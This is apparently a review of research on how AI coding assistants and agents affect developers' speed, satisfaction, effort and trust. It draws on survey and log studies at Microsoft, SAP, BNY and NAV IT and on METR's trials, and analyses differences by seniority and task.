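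In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported the original's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days. GitHub later rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that this took about three and a half months and that one engineer led most of the work with a team's support. The engineer estimated the AI bill at about $120,000.

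Some arithmetic shows what supervision can mean at this pace:

535,000 lines ÷ 11 days ≈ 48,600 lines a day

48,600 lines ÷ 8 hours ≈ 6,100 lines an hour, or about 100 a minute

Nobody can review 100 lines of code a minute for eight hours, so the engineer can't have supervised the port by reading all of it closely. Supervision on this scale has to rely on automated tests, on agents checking other agents, and on a person deciding what to test and what to do about failures. A port suits this approach because, unlike in most development, an existing program already defines what the new code should do. An agent can give both versions the same input and detect a problem if the outputs differ, without asking anyone.

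The two cases show that one engineer, with agents and some help, can now direct a rewrite of half a million lines or more. It is unclear how much time the agents saved, because nobody rewrote the same software without them. The engineer at GitHub estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. That may well be right, and the saving would be big even if the estimate were far off. But developers in METR's first trial got the same kind of estimate wrong, and the engineer made this one just after finishing the work, knowing how it had turned out.

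It may also be the wrong comparison. Without agents, GitHub might have kept the old software rather than spend a team's year on a rewrite. In that case, the benefit is what the new version does better, minus the engineer's months and the $120,000, which can't be measured by counting lines or hours.

Readers also hear mainly about the rewrites that worked, because successes make better articles than abandoned attempts. Anthropic owns Bun and made the model that ported it, and GitHub sells the agent it rebuilt, so both companies had a reason to publicise the results.

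Finally, how quickly software is built is weak evidence of how well it will hold up. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) examined a suite of 12 applications that appeared on GitHub over 12 days of public development with coding agents. They warn that these are early versions and that nobody has verified whether they are complete or reliable. Bun and Copilot are better test cases because their many users will find faults quickly, but the evidence will come from the repairs their developers have to make over the next few years.

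## What developers report about satisfaction, effort and speed

In three recent studies that cover all five SPACE dimensions of productivity, most developers who use AI like it and feel faster, but many are also exhausted. Earlier research was usually narrower. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a review of 39 studies from before 2025, of which about 90% covered at least two dimensions but only 15% covered more than three. Researchers paid little attention to communication and almost none to well-being.

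### Five dimensions in three studies

*The SPACE of AI* (Houck, Lowdermilk et al., 2025) combined interviews and observation with a survey of more than 500 developers, most of whom worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. According to Engineering Enablement's newsletter summary, also titled *The SPACE of AI*, 90% of regular users said AI made them more productive and 80% would be disappointed to lose it. Houck (2024) presented almost the same figures in June 2024, so respondents were probably describing the autocomplete and chat tools then available.

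For *The Fast and Spurious* (2026), Afroz, Feng and colleagues surveyed 415 practitioners, most with more than five years' experience, from 56 open-source communities. They compared those who used AI often or always with those who used it sometimes, rarely or never.

*Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people on three projects at a large consulting firm for about 13 months from October 2023. Partway through, the firm gave them Copilot and an internal chatbot. The study measured output in story points, the scores teams use to estimate the size of pieces of work.

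| Dimension | Houck and colleagues: AI users | Afroz and colleagues: frequent AI users | Tomaz and colleagues: after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | 62% more satisfied with their job | 69% find their workload manageable, 65% are exhausted | about 90% satisfied with the tools |
| Performance | 71% deliver more value | 67% saw no rise in the share of tests passed | 59% more story points, on one project |
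| Activity | 88% complete more tasks | 48% make more commits | no significant change in lines committed |
| Communication and collaboration | 48% collaborate better | over 90% saw no fall in meetings | less writing code together, more reviewing |
| Efficiency and flow | 82% do their job more efficiently | at least 64% spend no more time on each task | about 81% feel they deliver faster |

The studies agree that many developers feel AI speeds up their own work, and that it changes collaboration less. Interviews by Houck and colleagues suggest that collaboration might change even if the number of meetings doesn't. Managers noticed fewer interruptions because developers took quick coding questions to AI instead of their colleagues. One executive said this spared people the "reputational damage" of asking something basic.

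The performance results look contradictory mainly because each team measured something different. Houck and colleagues asked developers whether they delivered more value. Afroz and colleagues asked about lines of code changed, tests passed and new programming commands learned, although lines of code would normally count as a measure of activity, not performance. Tomaz and colleagues counted completed story points. A developer could deliver more value and complete more story points while their code passes the same share of tests.

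None of the percentages measures the size of a gain. If 88 of a team's 100 developers each completed 2% more tasks and the rest completed the same number as before, 88% could truthfully report an increase, but the team's output would rise by less than 2%. The survey by Houck and colleagues also reports these benefits only for people who use AI, so its figures exclude anyone who tried AI and gave up.

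Afroz and colleagues found that the median scores for all five dimensions stayed in a neutral range, even among frequent users. They conclude that much of the apparent gain is "spurious", because the effort developers save on writing code goes into reviewing and checking it. As evidence, they report that 84% of frequent users saw no fall in the time they spent on code review. But someone who saves five hours of coding and spends one extra hour reviewing is part of that 84% and still saves four hours overall. One respondent described roughly this trade-off. Another said that AI gets a job 70% done in a few minutes, but that finishing the rest takes almost as long as the whole job used to. The survey didn't measure hours, so it can't show which experience is more typical.

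Its findings on well-being are also hard to attribute to AI. Respondents reported how they felt at the time, not what had changed. Frequent users were more likely than others to find their workload manageable (69% against 55%) and less likely to be losing interest in their work (46% against 60%). But people with manageable workloads may have more time to learn new tools. Exhaustion was about equally common in both groups, at 65% and 63%.

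### Satisfied developers without more activity

The consulting firm's teams were highly satisfied with the tools, and most people felt faster, but the amount of code they committed hardly changed. Tomaz and colleagues conclude that AI raised the value of each line of code rather than the number of lines. This is plausible, since developers said they spent less time searching forums and doing repetitive work.

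However, the evidence that output rose is weak. The 59% increase comes from one project, where developers completed 281 story points before adopting the tools and 447 afterwards. Planned work rose from 447 points to 1,155, so the share completed fell from 63% to 39%. Story points are estimates, so a team that starts assigning more points to the same work will appear to do more. Tomaz and colleagues report significance tests for planned and unfinished points, but not for completed ones.

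The finding that activity stayed flat is also uncertain. It comes from 349 commits averaging about 1,300 lines each, and a moderate change would be easy to miss with so few commits of that size. The researchers also surveyed developers about satisfaction only after the tools arrived, so the 90% figure shows what developers thought of the tools but not whether their well-being improved.

A much larger survey at the bank BNY supports the idea that people can value a tool without saving much time. Chen and colleagues found that, of the developers who answered, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, but around 60% reported that it saved them less than an hour a week, which is under 2.5% of a 40-hour week.

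Among the 2,754 people who answered both questions, the correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was 0.34, so the two measures share about 12% of their variation (0.34 squared). Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied although they reported saving at most half an hour a week, and more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. In interviews, developers valued solving problems without searching the web or "poking people individually" for help.

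### Productivity and mental load at SAP

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025), a study by researchers at the software firm SAP, looked more closely at effort by following 22 developers at two Californian offices. At the start and end of the study, participants did short set tasks such as fixing a bug or summarising an email. In between, they did their normal work and logged each task, including whether they had used AI and how productive and mentally loaded they felt. A wristband recorded their heart activity, skin conductance and temperature, but the published findings on mental load come from the developers' own ratings.

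The developers logged 445 tasks and used AI on 120 of them. They felt more productive on the tasks where they used AI, and they also felt a greater mental load.

The mix of tasks may explain part of this. Developers used AI on 55% of development tasks, such as coding and debugging, but on only 8% of meetings and other work. Development is demanding with or without AI, so a follow-up paper, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), compares development tasks only with one another.

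| Average rating on development tasks | With AI | Without AI | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental load, from 1 to 7 | 4.72 | 4.14 | +0.58 | +0.15 to +1.01 |
| Felt productivity, on a six-point scale | 3.93 | 3.72 | +0.22 | −0.17 to +0.61 |

Within development work, there is fairly good evidence that tasks felt more demanding with AI, but only weak evidence that they felt more productive. It is unclear how much of the original productivity finding came from the mix of tasks. The follow-up reports an average productivity rating of 4.57 for all development tasks, which can hardly be right if the averages with and without AI were both below 4.

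Developers felt more productive when they judged that the AI had helped (4.00 versus 3.27), but their mental load was about the same either way. This may be because reading and checking the output takes effort whether or not it is useful. But the comparison includes only about 12 development tasks on which the AI didn't help.

In the set tasks, by contrast, developers reported a lower workload when they used only Copilot's suggestions or only its chat than when they worked without Copilot. When they used both on the same task, the workload was about as high as without Copilot. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think that switching between the two takes effort. But developers might also turn to chat because a task is hard and the suggestions have failed, so the task's difficulty could explain both the switch and the workload.

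The same problem affects the logs of ordinary work. If developers save AI for their hardest tasks, the tasks they do with AI will feel more demanding than the rest, even if AI makes each of them easier. The assigned tasks were small and similar in difficulty, which reduces this problem but makes them less like normal work.

### Relief from tedious work and loss of enjoyable work

When asked before the study, the SAP developers agreed most strongly that AI helped with monotonous tasks, averaging 4.50 out of 5. They agreed less strongly that it helped with tasks they enjoyed (3.64). The average for whether AI made them feel more fulfilled was 2.91, and 10 of the 22 developers disagreed that it did.

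At the consulting firm, too, developers liked the tools best for routine work such as writing unit tests, which check one small part of a program. Fewer than a quarter were positive about the tools' help in connecting to older data systems. One senior developer found Copilot almost flawless at repeating a test pattern for simple code but unreliable for complex code.

Some developers in the survey by Afroz and colleagues were glad to be rid of repetitive tasks, while others missed the work they had given up. One said they were getting through "mountains of work" but "losing my passion for the craft". Another did not want to hand coding over to AI and "become a professional code reviewer".

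Two tools that save the same amount of time can affect a developer differently. In a hypothetical week, a developer spends 12 hours on tedious coding, 16 on coding she enjoys, and 12 on meetings and other work. One tool does half of the tedious coding, saving her six hours. The other, an agent, does half of the enjoyable coding, saving eight hours but adding two hours of checking.

| Hours a week | Before | Help with tedious coding | Help with enjoyable coding |
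|---|---|---|---|
| Tedious coding | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Enjoyable coding | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Checking the agent's code | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Meetings and other work | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 34 | 34 |
| Share of her time that she enjoys | 40% | 47% | 24% |

In either case, if her employer asked, she would say the tool saved six hours. Early autocomplete was closer to the first case, but agents can produce the second because they take on whole tasks, including the interesting ones. High satisfaction with the tools of 2024 is therefore a poor guide to how developers will feel once agents write most of their code.

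A developer might also use the time AI saves for something she likes better. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports answers from 331 Microsoft developers who were asked what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Of these, 36.9% described work they previously couldn't do, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents or building software for them. The most common answer, at 45%, was familiar work done faster, even though the question was about new abilities. A server specialist who can now build her own web pages may enjoy her job more even if she doesn't finish anything sooner.

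### Trust and frustration in larger surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 49,009 responses from 166 countries to its annual survey in May and June 2025, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Among respondents, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, and 47% used them daily. But trust in the tools' output fell, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). Afroz and colleagues report that only 29% trusted the tools' accuracy.

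The survey suggests why. Two-thirds of respondents complained of answers that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took more time. An almost-right answer can take longer to deal with than one that is plainly wrong. A developer can quickly discard code that fails as soon as she runs it, but she may spend an afternoon tracing a bug that appears only when a customer combines two discount codes.

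People can reasonably use a tool more while trusting it less, because regular users see more of its mistakes and someone who checks everything doesn't need to trust it. Average trust can also fall without anyone changing their mind, if sceptics start using AI because their managers insist. In the *Dear Diary* trial, new users came to like Copilot more but not to trust it more.

Developers' answers about agents in 2025 resembled those about earlier tools. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 70% of agent users said agents saved them time on some tasks, and 69% said agents made them more productive. Only 17% saw better collaboration in their teams. Three-quarters of developers said they would ask a person if they didn't trust an AI answer.

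Agent use has since grown quickly. In the 2025 survey, 14% of respondents used agents at work every day. In a shorter Stack Overflow survey in April 2026, 37% did, according to a chart reposted by TraeAI. But the share who used no AI also rose, from 14% to 21%, which suggests that the two surveys reached different kinds of people. Our World in Data warns that Stack Overflow's respondents aren't a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. The annual survey also changed its question about AI use in 2026, from use in the "development process" to use "in your role at work".

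Distrust remained a problem in 2026. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a March survey in which distrust was the main barrier to learning with AI, mentioned by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. People who trust AI more may use it more often, or daily use may teach them when to trust it. Almost nobody relied on AI alone, and 58% used it with technical documentation.

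Atlassian, the company that makes Jira, also surveyed developers in 2026. *Speeding up coding alone won't translate into business outcomes* (Harris, 2026) reports that developers described mixed gains and growing frustration with AI coding tools, and that friction elsewhere in their work was using up the time they saved on coding. The records of longer code reviews are consistent with this. However, both survey sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. Atlassian sells software for coordinating work, so it benefits if firms decide that coordination problems are holding them back. Stack Overflow competes with AI tools to answer developers' questions.

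### Reported gains and commits at NAV IT

Few researchers have compared what individual developers report with records of the same people's work. Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues did so at NAV IT, the technology division of a large Norwegian public body, in *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (2025). They analysed 26,317 commits over two years from 39 developers, 25 of whom started using Copilot after it became available there in September 2023.

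The Copilot users committed code more than twice as often as the non-users, but they had already done so before they had Copilot. Comparing the two groups only after the rollout would have made the tool look very effective. The users added an average of 188 lines a week in the year before the rollout and 200 in the year after, and none of the measures of their activity showed a statistically significant change.

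In spring 2024, the researchers asked the Copilot users how their productivity had changed, on a scale from a major decrease to a major increase. Nobody reported a decrease, although many were committing less often than before. The correlation between reported change in productivity and change in weekly commits was 0.17 (p = 0.41).

There could still be a moderately strong link between the two, because with only 25 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.53. Most answers were either no change or a slight increase, and this limited variation makes a correlation harder to detect. The commits also came only from public projects, so the data wouldn't show if a developer had moved to private work.

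In interviews, developers described benefits that the commit counts could have missed. One said that Copilot saved time on template code and looking up syntax, and that it was now rarer to struggle all day with something that might lead nowhere. Another had used Copilot in his spare time and liked that part of programming had become a hobby. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may have felt more productive partly because they expected to.

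### Why reports and records differ

Effort is usually a reasonable guide to time. In the SAP study, the set tasks that felt harder also tended to take longer. Effort can be a less reliable guide when developers use AI. For example, a developer might write a function by hand in 60 minutes of hard concentration, or in 70 minutes with AI, with half of that time spent waiting or reading. Using AI may feel quicker because it is less work. This may partly explain why developers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, as some of them found the work less effortful with AI.

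Large successes are also easier to remember than small losses. Suppose a developer uses AI on 20 tasks. On one, it finds a bug that she would have needed three more hours to track down, and on each of the other 19, she loses 12 minutes to prompts and corrections. She has saved 180 minutes and lost 228, a net loss of 48 minutes. But she will probably remember the bug and forget most of the delays.

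To report that AI saved time, a developer has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it, which gets harder as she gets used to the tool. After a year of using an agent every day, she may remember her earlier work as slower than it was.

Expectations can also influence the answers. People whose managers encourage AI may not want to admit that it hasn't helped, even in an anonymous survey. The form of the question can matter as much. The choices for time saved in the BNY survey ran from none to more than two hours a week, so developers couldn't report that Copilot had slowed them down.

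These errors mostly make AI look better than it is, but not always. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues point out that participants in the web-server trial of early Copilot underestimated how much time it had saved them. So researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount.

Developers are sometimes right that their work goes more smoothly with an AI tool, even when their commit logs show no gain. If Copilot saves a developer three hours a week and she uses them to plan a feature properly, help a colleague or go home on time, her number of commits will stay the same. If it falls, that might be because she has stopped pursuing bad ideas.

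### Evidence about experience and evidence about speed

Asking developers is the most direct way to learn whether they are exhausted or bored. Counting commits can't replace asking them, and employers have practical reasons to care how developers feel, since unhappy people may leave. Stray and colleagues therefore advise companies to ask developers about AI tools as well as measure output.

But many surveys ask developers whether AI increases their job satisfaction, which requires them to judge both how satisfied they are and why. They know how satisfied they are, but they may be wrong about the cause if, for example, they also got a better manager that year. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking only how satisfied developers are, then comparing how the answers change over time for those who get the tool and those who don't, a method called difference-in-differences.

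Tomaz and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96 for their survey, close to the maximum of 1, which means that people who gave high ratings on one question tended to do so on the others. This consistency doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because general enthusiasm for a new tool would produce the same pattern. Tomaz and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may have raised the ratings.

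The case against using self-reports to measure speed is much stronger. METR's participants thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and at NAV IT nobody reported a fall in productivity, regardless of how their commit activity had changed. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. If developers overestimate the time they save by an average of 20 percentage points, a survey of 50,000 people will still give an estimate about 20 points too high.

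Developers also report saving less time than the general enthusiasm suggests. Stray and colleagues cite a Danish survey by Humlum and Vestergaard in which software developers reported saving 6.5% of their working hours if their employers encouraged AI use, and 3.9% if their employers didn't. Encouragement may have helped developers use the tools better, or made them more willing to report a benefit.

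Repeated surveys could still help measure changes in speed. If the same developers reported saving one hour a week last year and four this year, and their tendency to exaggerate stayed the same, the tools have probably improved. But a move from autocomplete to agents could change that tendency, because developers who spend less time typing and more time waiting may judge time differently. A company can check this by asking a few dozen developers to estimate how long recent tasks took, then comparing the estimates with recorded times, separately for tasks done with and without AI.

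## Which developers and which tasks gain most

Researchers usually report one average for all developers, whether they time them or survey them. That average can be a poor guide to how a tool affects a particular person or task. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a tool that greatly helps less experienced developers but slows down experts. Researchers call real differences like these heterogeneity.

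### How an average of zero can hide large effects

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 30% on five of them and adds 30% to the other five.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI on everything | Hours with AI only where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five that suit AI | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Five that don't | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| All ten | 10 | 10 | 8.5 |

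A trial would find that the tool had an average effect of zero on this developer's time, and her manager might cancel the licence. But if she could tell which tasks the tool speeds up and used it only for those, she would save 15% of her time.

Now suppose a colleague has eight tasks that suit AI and two that don't. If he used AI on all ten, he would need 8.2 hours, a saving of 18%. He seems to benefit more from AI than she does, although it has the same effect on each kind of task for both of them. When some developers gain more than others, the reason may therefore be that they do different tasks.

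"Who gains most?" can mean who adopts the tools, who uses them most, who benefits most from using them, or whose extra output is worth most. The answers may differ.

### Who tries the tools and who keeps using them

In Microsoft's experiment with an early version of Copilot, Cui and colleagues found that 81.6% of developers with below-median time at the company eventually tried the tool, compared with 72.1% of the others. The newer developers were also more likely to be using it more than a month later. Adoption differed less by job level (79.2% of junior developers and 74.4% of senior developers), and both levels kept using the tool at similar rates.

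Junior engineers at the same company were more hesitant to try command-line agents in 2026. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that the two most junior grades had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level engineers, while the grade above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. One developer thought the tools suited senior people, who can break work into pieces and check the results.

Colleagues' use of the tool predicted whether an engineer would try it much better than seniority did. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the people who shared her manager's manager had recently used it. That would raise a 5% chance of starting in a given week to about 14%. Colleagues may have persuaded each other, but people in the same part of a company also tend to have similar work and attitudes.

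Engineers who had used Copilot in their code editors were more likely to try the command-line version, but had 12% to 15% lower odds of using it regularly in the first two weeks. They may have returned to the tool they knew.

Daniotti et al. estimate that newcomers on public GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%. They did not find that newcomers gained more from this heavier use.

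### Gains from early Copilot by seniority

Cui and colleagues split Microsoft's developers into two halves in three different ways and estimated how much using Copilot increased the number of pull requests in each half. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published p-values.

| How they divided developers | Gain in the lower half | Gain in the upper half | Gap in points (approximate 95% interval) |
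|---|---|---|---|
| Time at Microsoft | 39% | 13% | 26 (−15 to +67) |
| Job level | 40% | 7% | 33 (−10 to +76) |
| Pull requests before the experiment | 33% | 24% | 9 (−30 to +48) |

All three gaps favour newer, more junior or less productive developers, as do the gaps for commits and builds, but every interval includes zero. When developers are divided into quarters by earlier output, the gains also don't fall steadily from the least productive quarter to the most. They are 15%, 53%, 31% and 18%.

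People who repeat these findings tend to leave out the uncertainty. Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* reports gains of 27% to 39% for newer and more junior staff and 8% to 13% for senior staff. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) gives 21% to 40% for juniors and 7% to 16% for seniors. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest estimate for three outcomes (pull requests, commits and builds), though it could be mistaken for a confidence interval.

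The effect of offering Copilot provides stronger evidence of a difference by tenure. The offer raised pull requests by 15% among newer staff and lowered them by 5% among longer-serving staff, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain (p < 0.01). Cui and colleagues warn that the gap could reflect differences in how many people used the tool as well as in how much they gained from it.

Differences in take-up probably explain little of the gap in gains between newer staff and others. If Copilot raised every user's output by 26%, and 50% of newer staff and 40% of the others used it, offering it would raise average output by 13% among newer staff and about 10% among the others. Cui and colleagues also report that the gaps in gains from use often become statistically significant when they don't give extra weight to the weeks with the largest differences in adoption.

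Newer staff probably gained more from early Copilot, but how much more is unclear. Microsoft randomised access within each group, so the estimated gains can be compared. It couldn't randomise seniority, so the experiment doesn't show that being new caused the larger gain. New staff may, for example, have had more routine work.

### Gains from agents by seniority and activity

The pattern was different for command-line agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that mid-level engineers merged 21.3% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them. Engineers at more junior levels and managers at more senior levels gained more. Gains were also larger among Microsoft's newest and longest-serving staff than among those in between.

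Engineers in their first year had the largest gain. The researchers excluded anyone who had been at the company for less than six months when they first used the tools, because new hires naturally merge more as they learn the job. Some of the remaining first-year engineers may still have been settling in, however. Microsoft did not randomise when people used the agents, so the managers' gains may partly reflect the weeks in which they had more time to code.

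Demirer and colleagues grouped GitHub developers by how many commits they had been making. The bracketed numbers in the table are approximate gains in commits per week, calculated by multiplying each group's percentage by its earlier average.

| Earlier activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% (0.8) | +217% (0.9) | +105% (0.3) |
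| Second quarter | +26% (0.9) | +113% (1.7) | +35% (0.5) |
| Third quarter | +21% (1.6) | +79% (3.3) | +17% (0.7) |
| Most active quarter | +21% (5.1) | +62% (12.8) | +7% (1.4) |

The least active developers had the largest percentage gains with every kind of tool, but the most active added far more commits. With interactive agents, the most active quarter added about 13 commits a week, while the least active quarter added fewer than one. AI therefore narrows the gap between developers in percentage terms but widens it in number of commits.

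Developers tend to become busier after a few quiet months, with or without AI. To keep this from inflating the gains of the least active group, Demirer and colleagues grouped each adopter and her matched non-adopter by the pair's average earlier activity.

Daniotti et al. found that senior developers gained more from AI than early-career developers, the opposite of the usual result. Among senior developers, AI use at the American average of 29% was associated with 6.2% more commits, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain. Senior developers were also the only group to branch out into new software libraries. Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced people understand AI-written code faster and spot its mistakes sooner. That is plausible, but the study did not measure how well developers checked code.

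### What "experienced" means in each study

The type of tool can't fully explain why these results differ. Autocomplete supplies syntax that a beginner might not remember, while agents are more useful to people who can divide up work and judge the results, so one might expect beginners to gain more from autocomplete and senior developers more from agents. But senior developers gained more in the data of Daniotti et al., which end in 2024, when most developers used autocomplete and chat. Microsoft's agents helped both junior engineers and senior managers more than the people in between.

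The studies also classify developers by different measures. For example, a programmer with twenty years' experience might have joined Microsoft last month and opened a GitHub account last year that she rarely uses because her work has always been private. Cui and colleagues would count her as short-tenure but senior. Daniotti et al., who measure experience by years on GitHub, would count her as a newcomer, and Demirer and colleagues would put her among the least active. She would be inexperienced by the standard of METR's first trial, which was long experience with a particular project.

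In the Copilot experiment, "long tenure" meant longer than the median, which was somewhere between two and four years. METR's developers, by comparison, had worked on their projects for five years on average.

Familiarity with the code could explain several findings. A new employee doesn't know where things are, and a senior manager may have forgotten, so both could benefit from a tool that can locate code in the project. Someone who has worked on the same code every day for five years needs that help less. This explanation fits the C-shaped curve and the slowdown among METR's developers, but nobody has tested it directly. It fits the results of Daniotti et al. less well, unless veteran GitHub users often start work on projects that are new to them.

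Practice with the tool may also affect the gain. When Cui and colleagues compared adopters with non-adopters, the increase in pull requests was about 2% in the first three months and 11% later. Their estimates based on random assignment were about 32% in both periods, but too imprecise to rule out an effect of practice. Demirer and colleagues found that, among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the gain rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, and they concluded that better models mattered more than practice.

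### Whose extra output is worth most

A large percentage gain can still be worth less than a small one. Suppose a junior and a senior developer each merge ten changes a month. AI raises the junior's output by three changes and the senior's by one. Each of the junior's extra changes is worth $400 to the company, and the senior's is worth $1,500. Reviewing any change costs $100 of a colleague's time:

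junior: 3 × ($400 − $100) = $900

senior: 1 × ($1,500 − $100) = $1,400

The junior gains three times as many changes as the senior, but the senior's gain is worth more. If each of the junior's changes were worth $600, the junior's gain would be worth more.

The studies of seniority don't provide these values. Mert Demirer told Walsh that his team couldn't judge the quality of the code developers produced with Copilot because it had no access to that code. A company would also have to consider whether a junior developer learns less by relying on AI, as participants did in the trial with the Trio library.

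### Which tasks suit AI

Researchers agree more about which tasks gain most from AI than about which developers do, but the evidence on tasks is weaker. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a review of 39 studies that concluded that AI's effect depends heavily on the type of task, the developer's experience and their familiarity with the code. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, found that researchers account for experience and task complexity inconsistently.

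| Feature of the task | Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routineness | Developers use assistants mainly to save typing and recall syntax, less for creative problems | Survey of 410 developers |
| Size | Developers solved more issues when they split them up | Observation of 19 developers who chose their own approach |
| Familiarity of the code | AI slowed METR's developers more on tasks they knew well | Random access to AI, but not random familiarity |
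| Clarity of the goal | Developers use AI either to reach a known goal faster or to explore options | Observation of how people work |
| Ease of checking | Developers say the tools suit people who can judge the output | Opinion |

Only the result on familiarity uses randomised data, and even there, familiar tasks might also be harder if maintainers keep the difficult parts of a project for themselves.

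The survey by Liang and colleagues measured what people used assistants for. Developers might use AI for routine code because it saves the most time there, or because they dislike writing it. Engineers at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that agents sped up repetitive tests and boilerplate (standard code that many programs need), but nobody timed them.

Barke and colleagues distinguish between reaching known goals and exploring. A developer who knows that a discount-code check should ignore capital letters can ask for exactly that and recognise the right answer. If she knows only that customers abandon their baskets at the last step, AI can suggest ideas, but she may spend an afternoon on the wrong one. AI could still be most valuable for exploration, since one good idea may matter more than an hour saved on typing.

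These features tend to occur together. The discount fix is small, routine, clear and easy to test, so if AI does well on it, we can't tell which feature helped. Programming language may matter too. Cui and colleagues suggest that Accenture's developers might have gained less because they used less common languages, on which Copilot had less training data, but they note that three companies are too few to test this.

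Researchers could run an experiment to separate the effect of easy checking from that of other features of a task. They could give every participant the same issue, give a randomly chosen half a good set of tests, and randomise AI access within each half. If AI saved more time for people who had the tests, ease of checking would be the likely reason.

### Tasks that developers expected to benefit

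In METR's late-2025 trial, developers working on real projects again forecast each task's time with and without AI before randomisation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* uses these forecasts to compare tasks. Across the published data, tasks took 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

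This suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps, as they did in METR's first trial. But the one-hour threshold also separates long tasks from short ones, since AI can't save an hour on a task that takes 40 minutes. The 12% may reflect task length more than developers' foresight. The analyst also chose the threshold after trying others and wanted one that favored large savings. The analysis gives no confidence intervals.

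A second model estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest was a saving of 25%. That figure is partly luck, because it is the highest of several dozen estimates. The model pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it.

The analyst used these figures to ask how much METR might have missed because developers withheld tasks or declined to take part. The calculation takes the average saving and the best developer's saving, then adds the 7-point gap between the two kinds of task to each. In round numbers:

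(6 + 13 + 25 + 32) ÷ 4 = 19

The published result is about 20%. Half of that average comes from assuming that the missing people resemble the developer who gained most, so it illustrates how large the selection effect could be rather than estimating the true saving.

### Why small trials miss real differences

A trial that is large enough to measure an average effect is often far too small to compare two groups. If researchers divide the tasks into equal halves, each half has half the data, which multiplies the standard error by √2. Subtracting one uncertain estimate from the other multiplies it by √2 again:

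standard error of the gap = √2 × √2 × standard error of the average effect = 2 × standard error of the average effect

Detecting a gap as large as the average effect takes four times as many tasks as detecting the average effect, and detecting a gap half that size takes sixteen times as many.

METR's published intervals imply a standard error of about 6 percentage points for its late-2025 trial as a whole, so the standard error of the 7-point gap between 12% and 5% would be at least 12 points. That gives an interval from about −17 to +31 points. To detect a true gap of 7 points reliably, METR would need around 20 times as many tasks, or about 16,000.

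Researchers also have to sort the tasks correctly. In the opening example, the gap between tasks that suit AI and tasks that don't is 60 points. If a forecast puts only 60% of each kind in the right group, tasks in one group will take 6% less time with AI on average, and tasks in the other will take 6% more. The measured gap falls to 12 points, though the real gap is still 60.

Comparisons between types of developer can also rest on small groups. Peng and colleagues thought the differences between participants in the web-server trial suggested that AI tools might help people enter software careers. But only 70 people finished, so splitting them into more and less experienced developers, with and without AI, would leave about 17 in each group.

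### Developers with disabilities

AI tools could help some developers with disabilities more than they help the average developer. Someone with a motor impairment may benefit from typing less, and a blind developer may benefit from finding information without searching through many files. In earlier studies, developers with visual impairments reported relying less on sighted colleagues. But some found that rapid suggestions overwhelmed them or that the tools worked badly with screen readers.

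*Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026) studied 199 developers whose public GitHub profiles mention a disability. It compared their activity before and after 18 December 2024, when GitHub made Copilot free for everyone. Of the 199, 121 had conditions such as ADHD and autism, 45 described themselves only as disabled, 20 had visual impairments and 13 were deaf.

In six of the seven subgroups large enough to test, the median developer made fewer commits, and in five of those six, the median developer also changed more lines of code. After correcting for the number of tests, Sesari and colleagues found only one statistically significant change, an increase in lines changed among people who described themselves as disabled. They detected no difference in activity changes between the broader disability groups, or between those groups and 70 other developers.

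These results provide very little evidence about Copilot itself. The researchers couldn't see who used it, and many developers had been paying for it since 2022. Only 17% of the developers with disabilities mentioned any AI tool in their commit descriptions, but actual use may have been much higher. Better agents also came out during 2025, and people changed jobs and projects.

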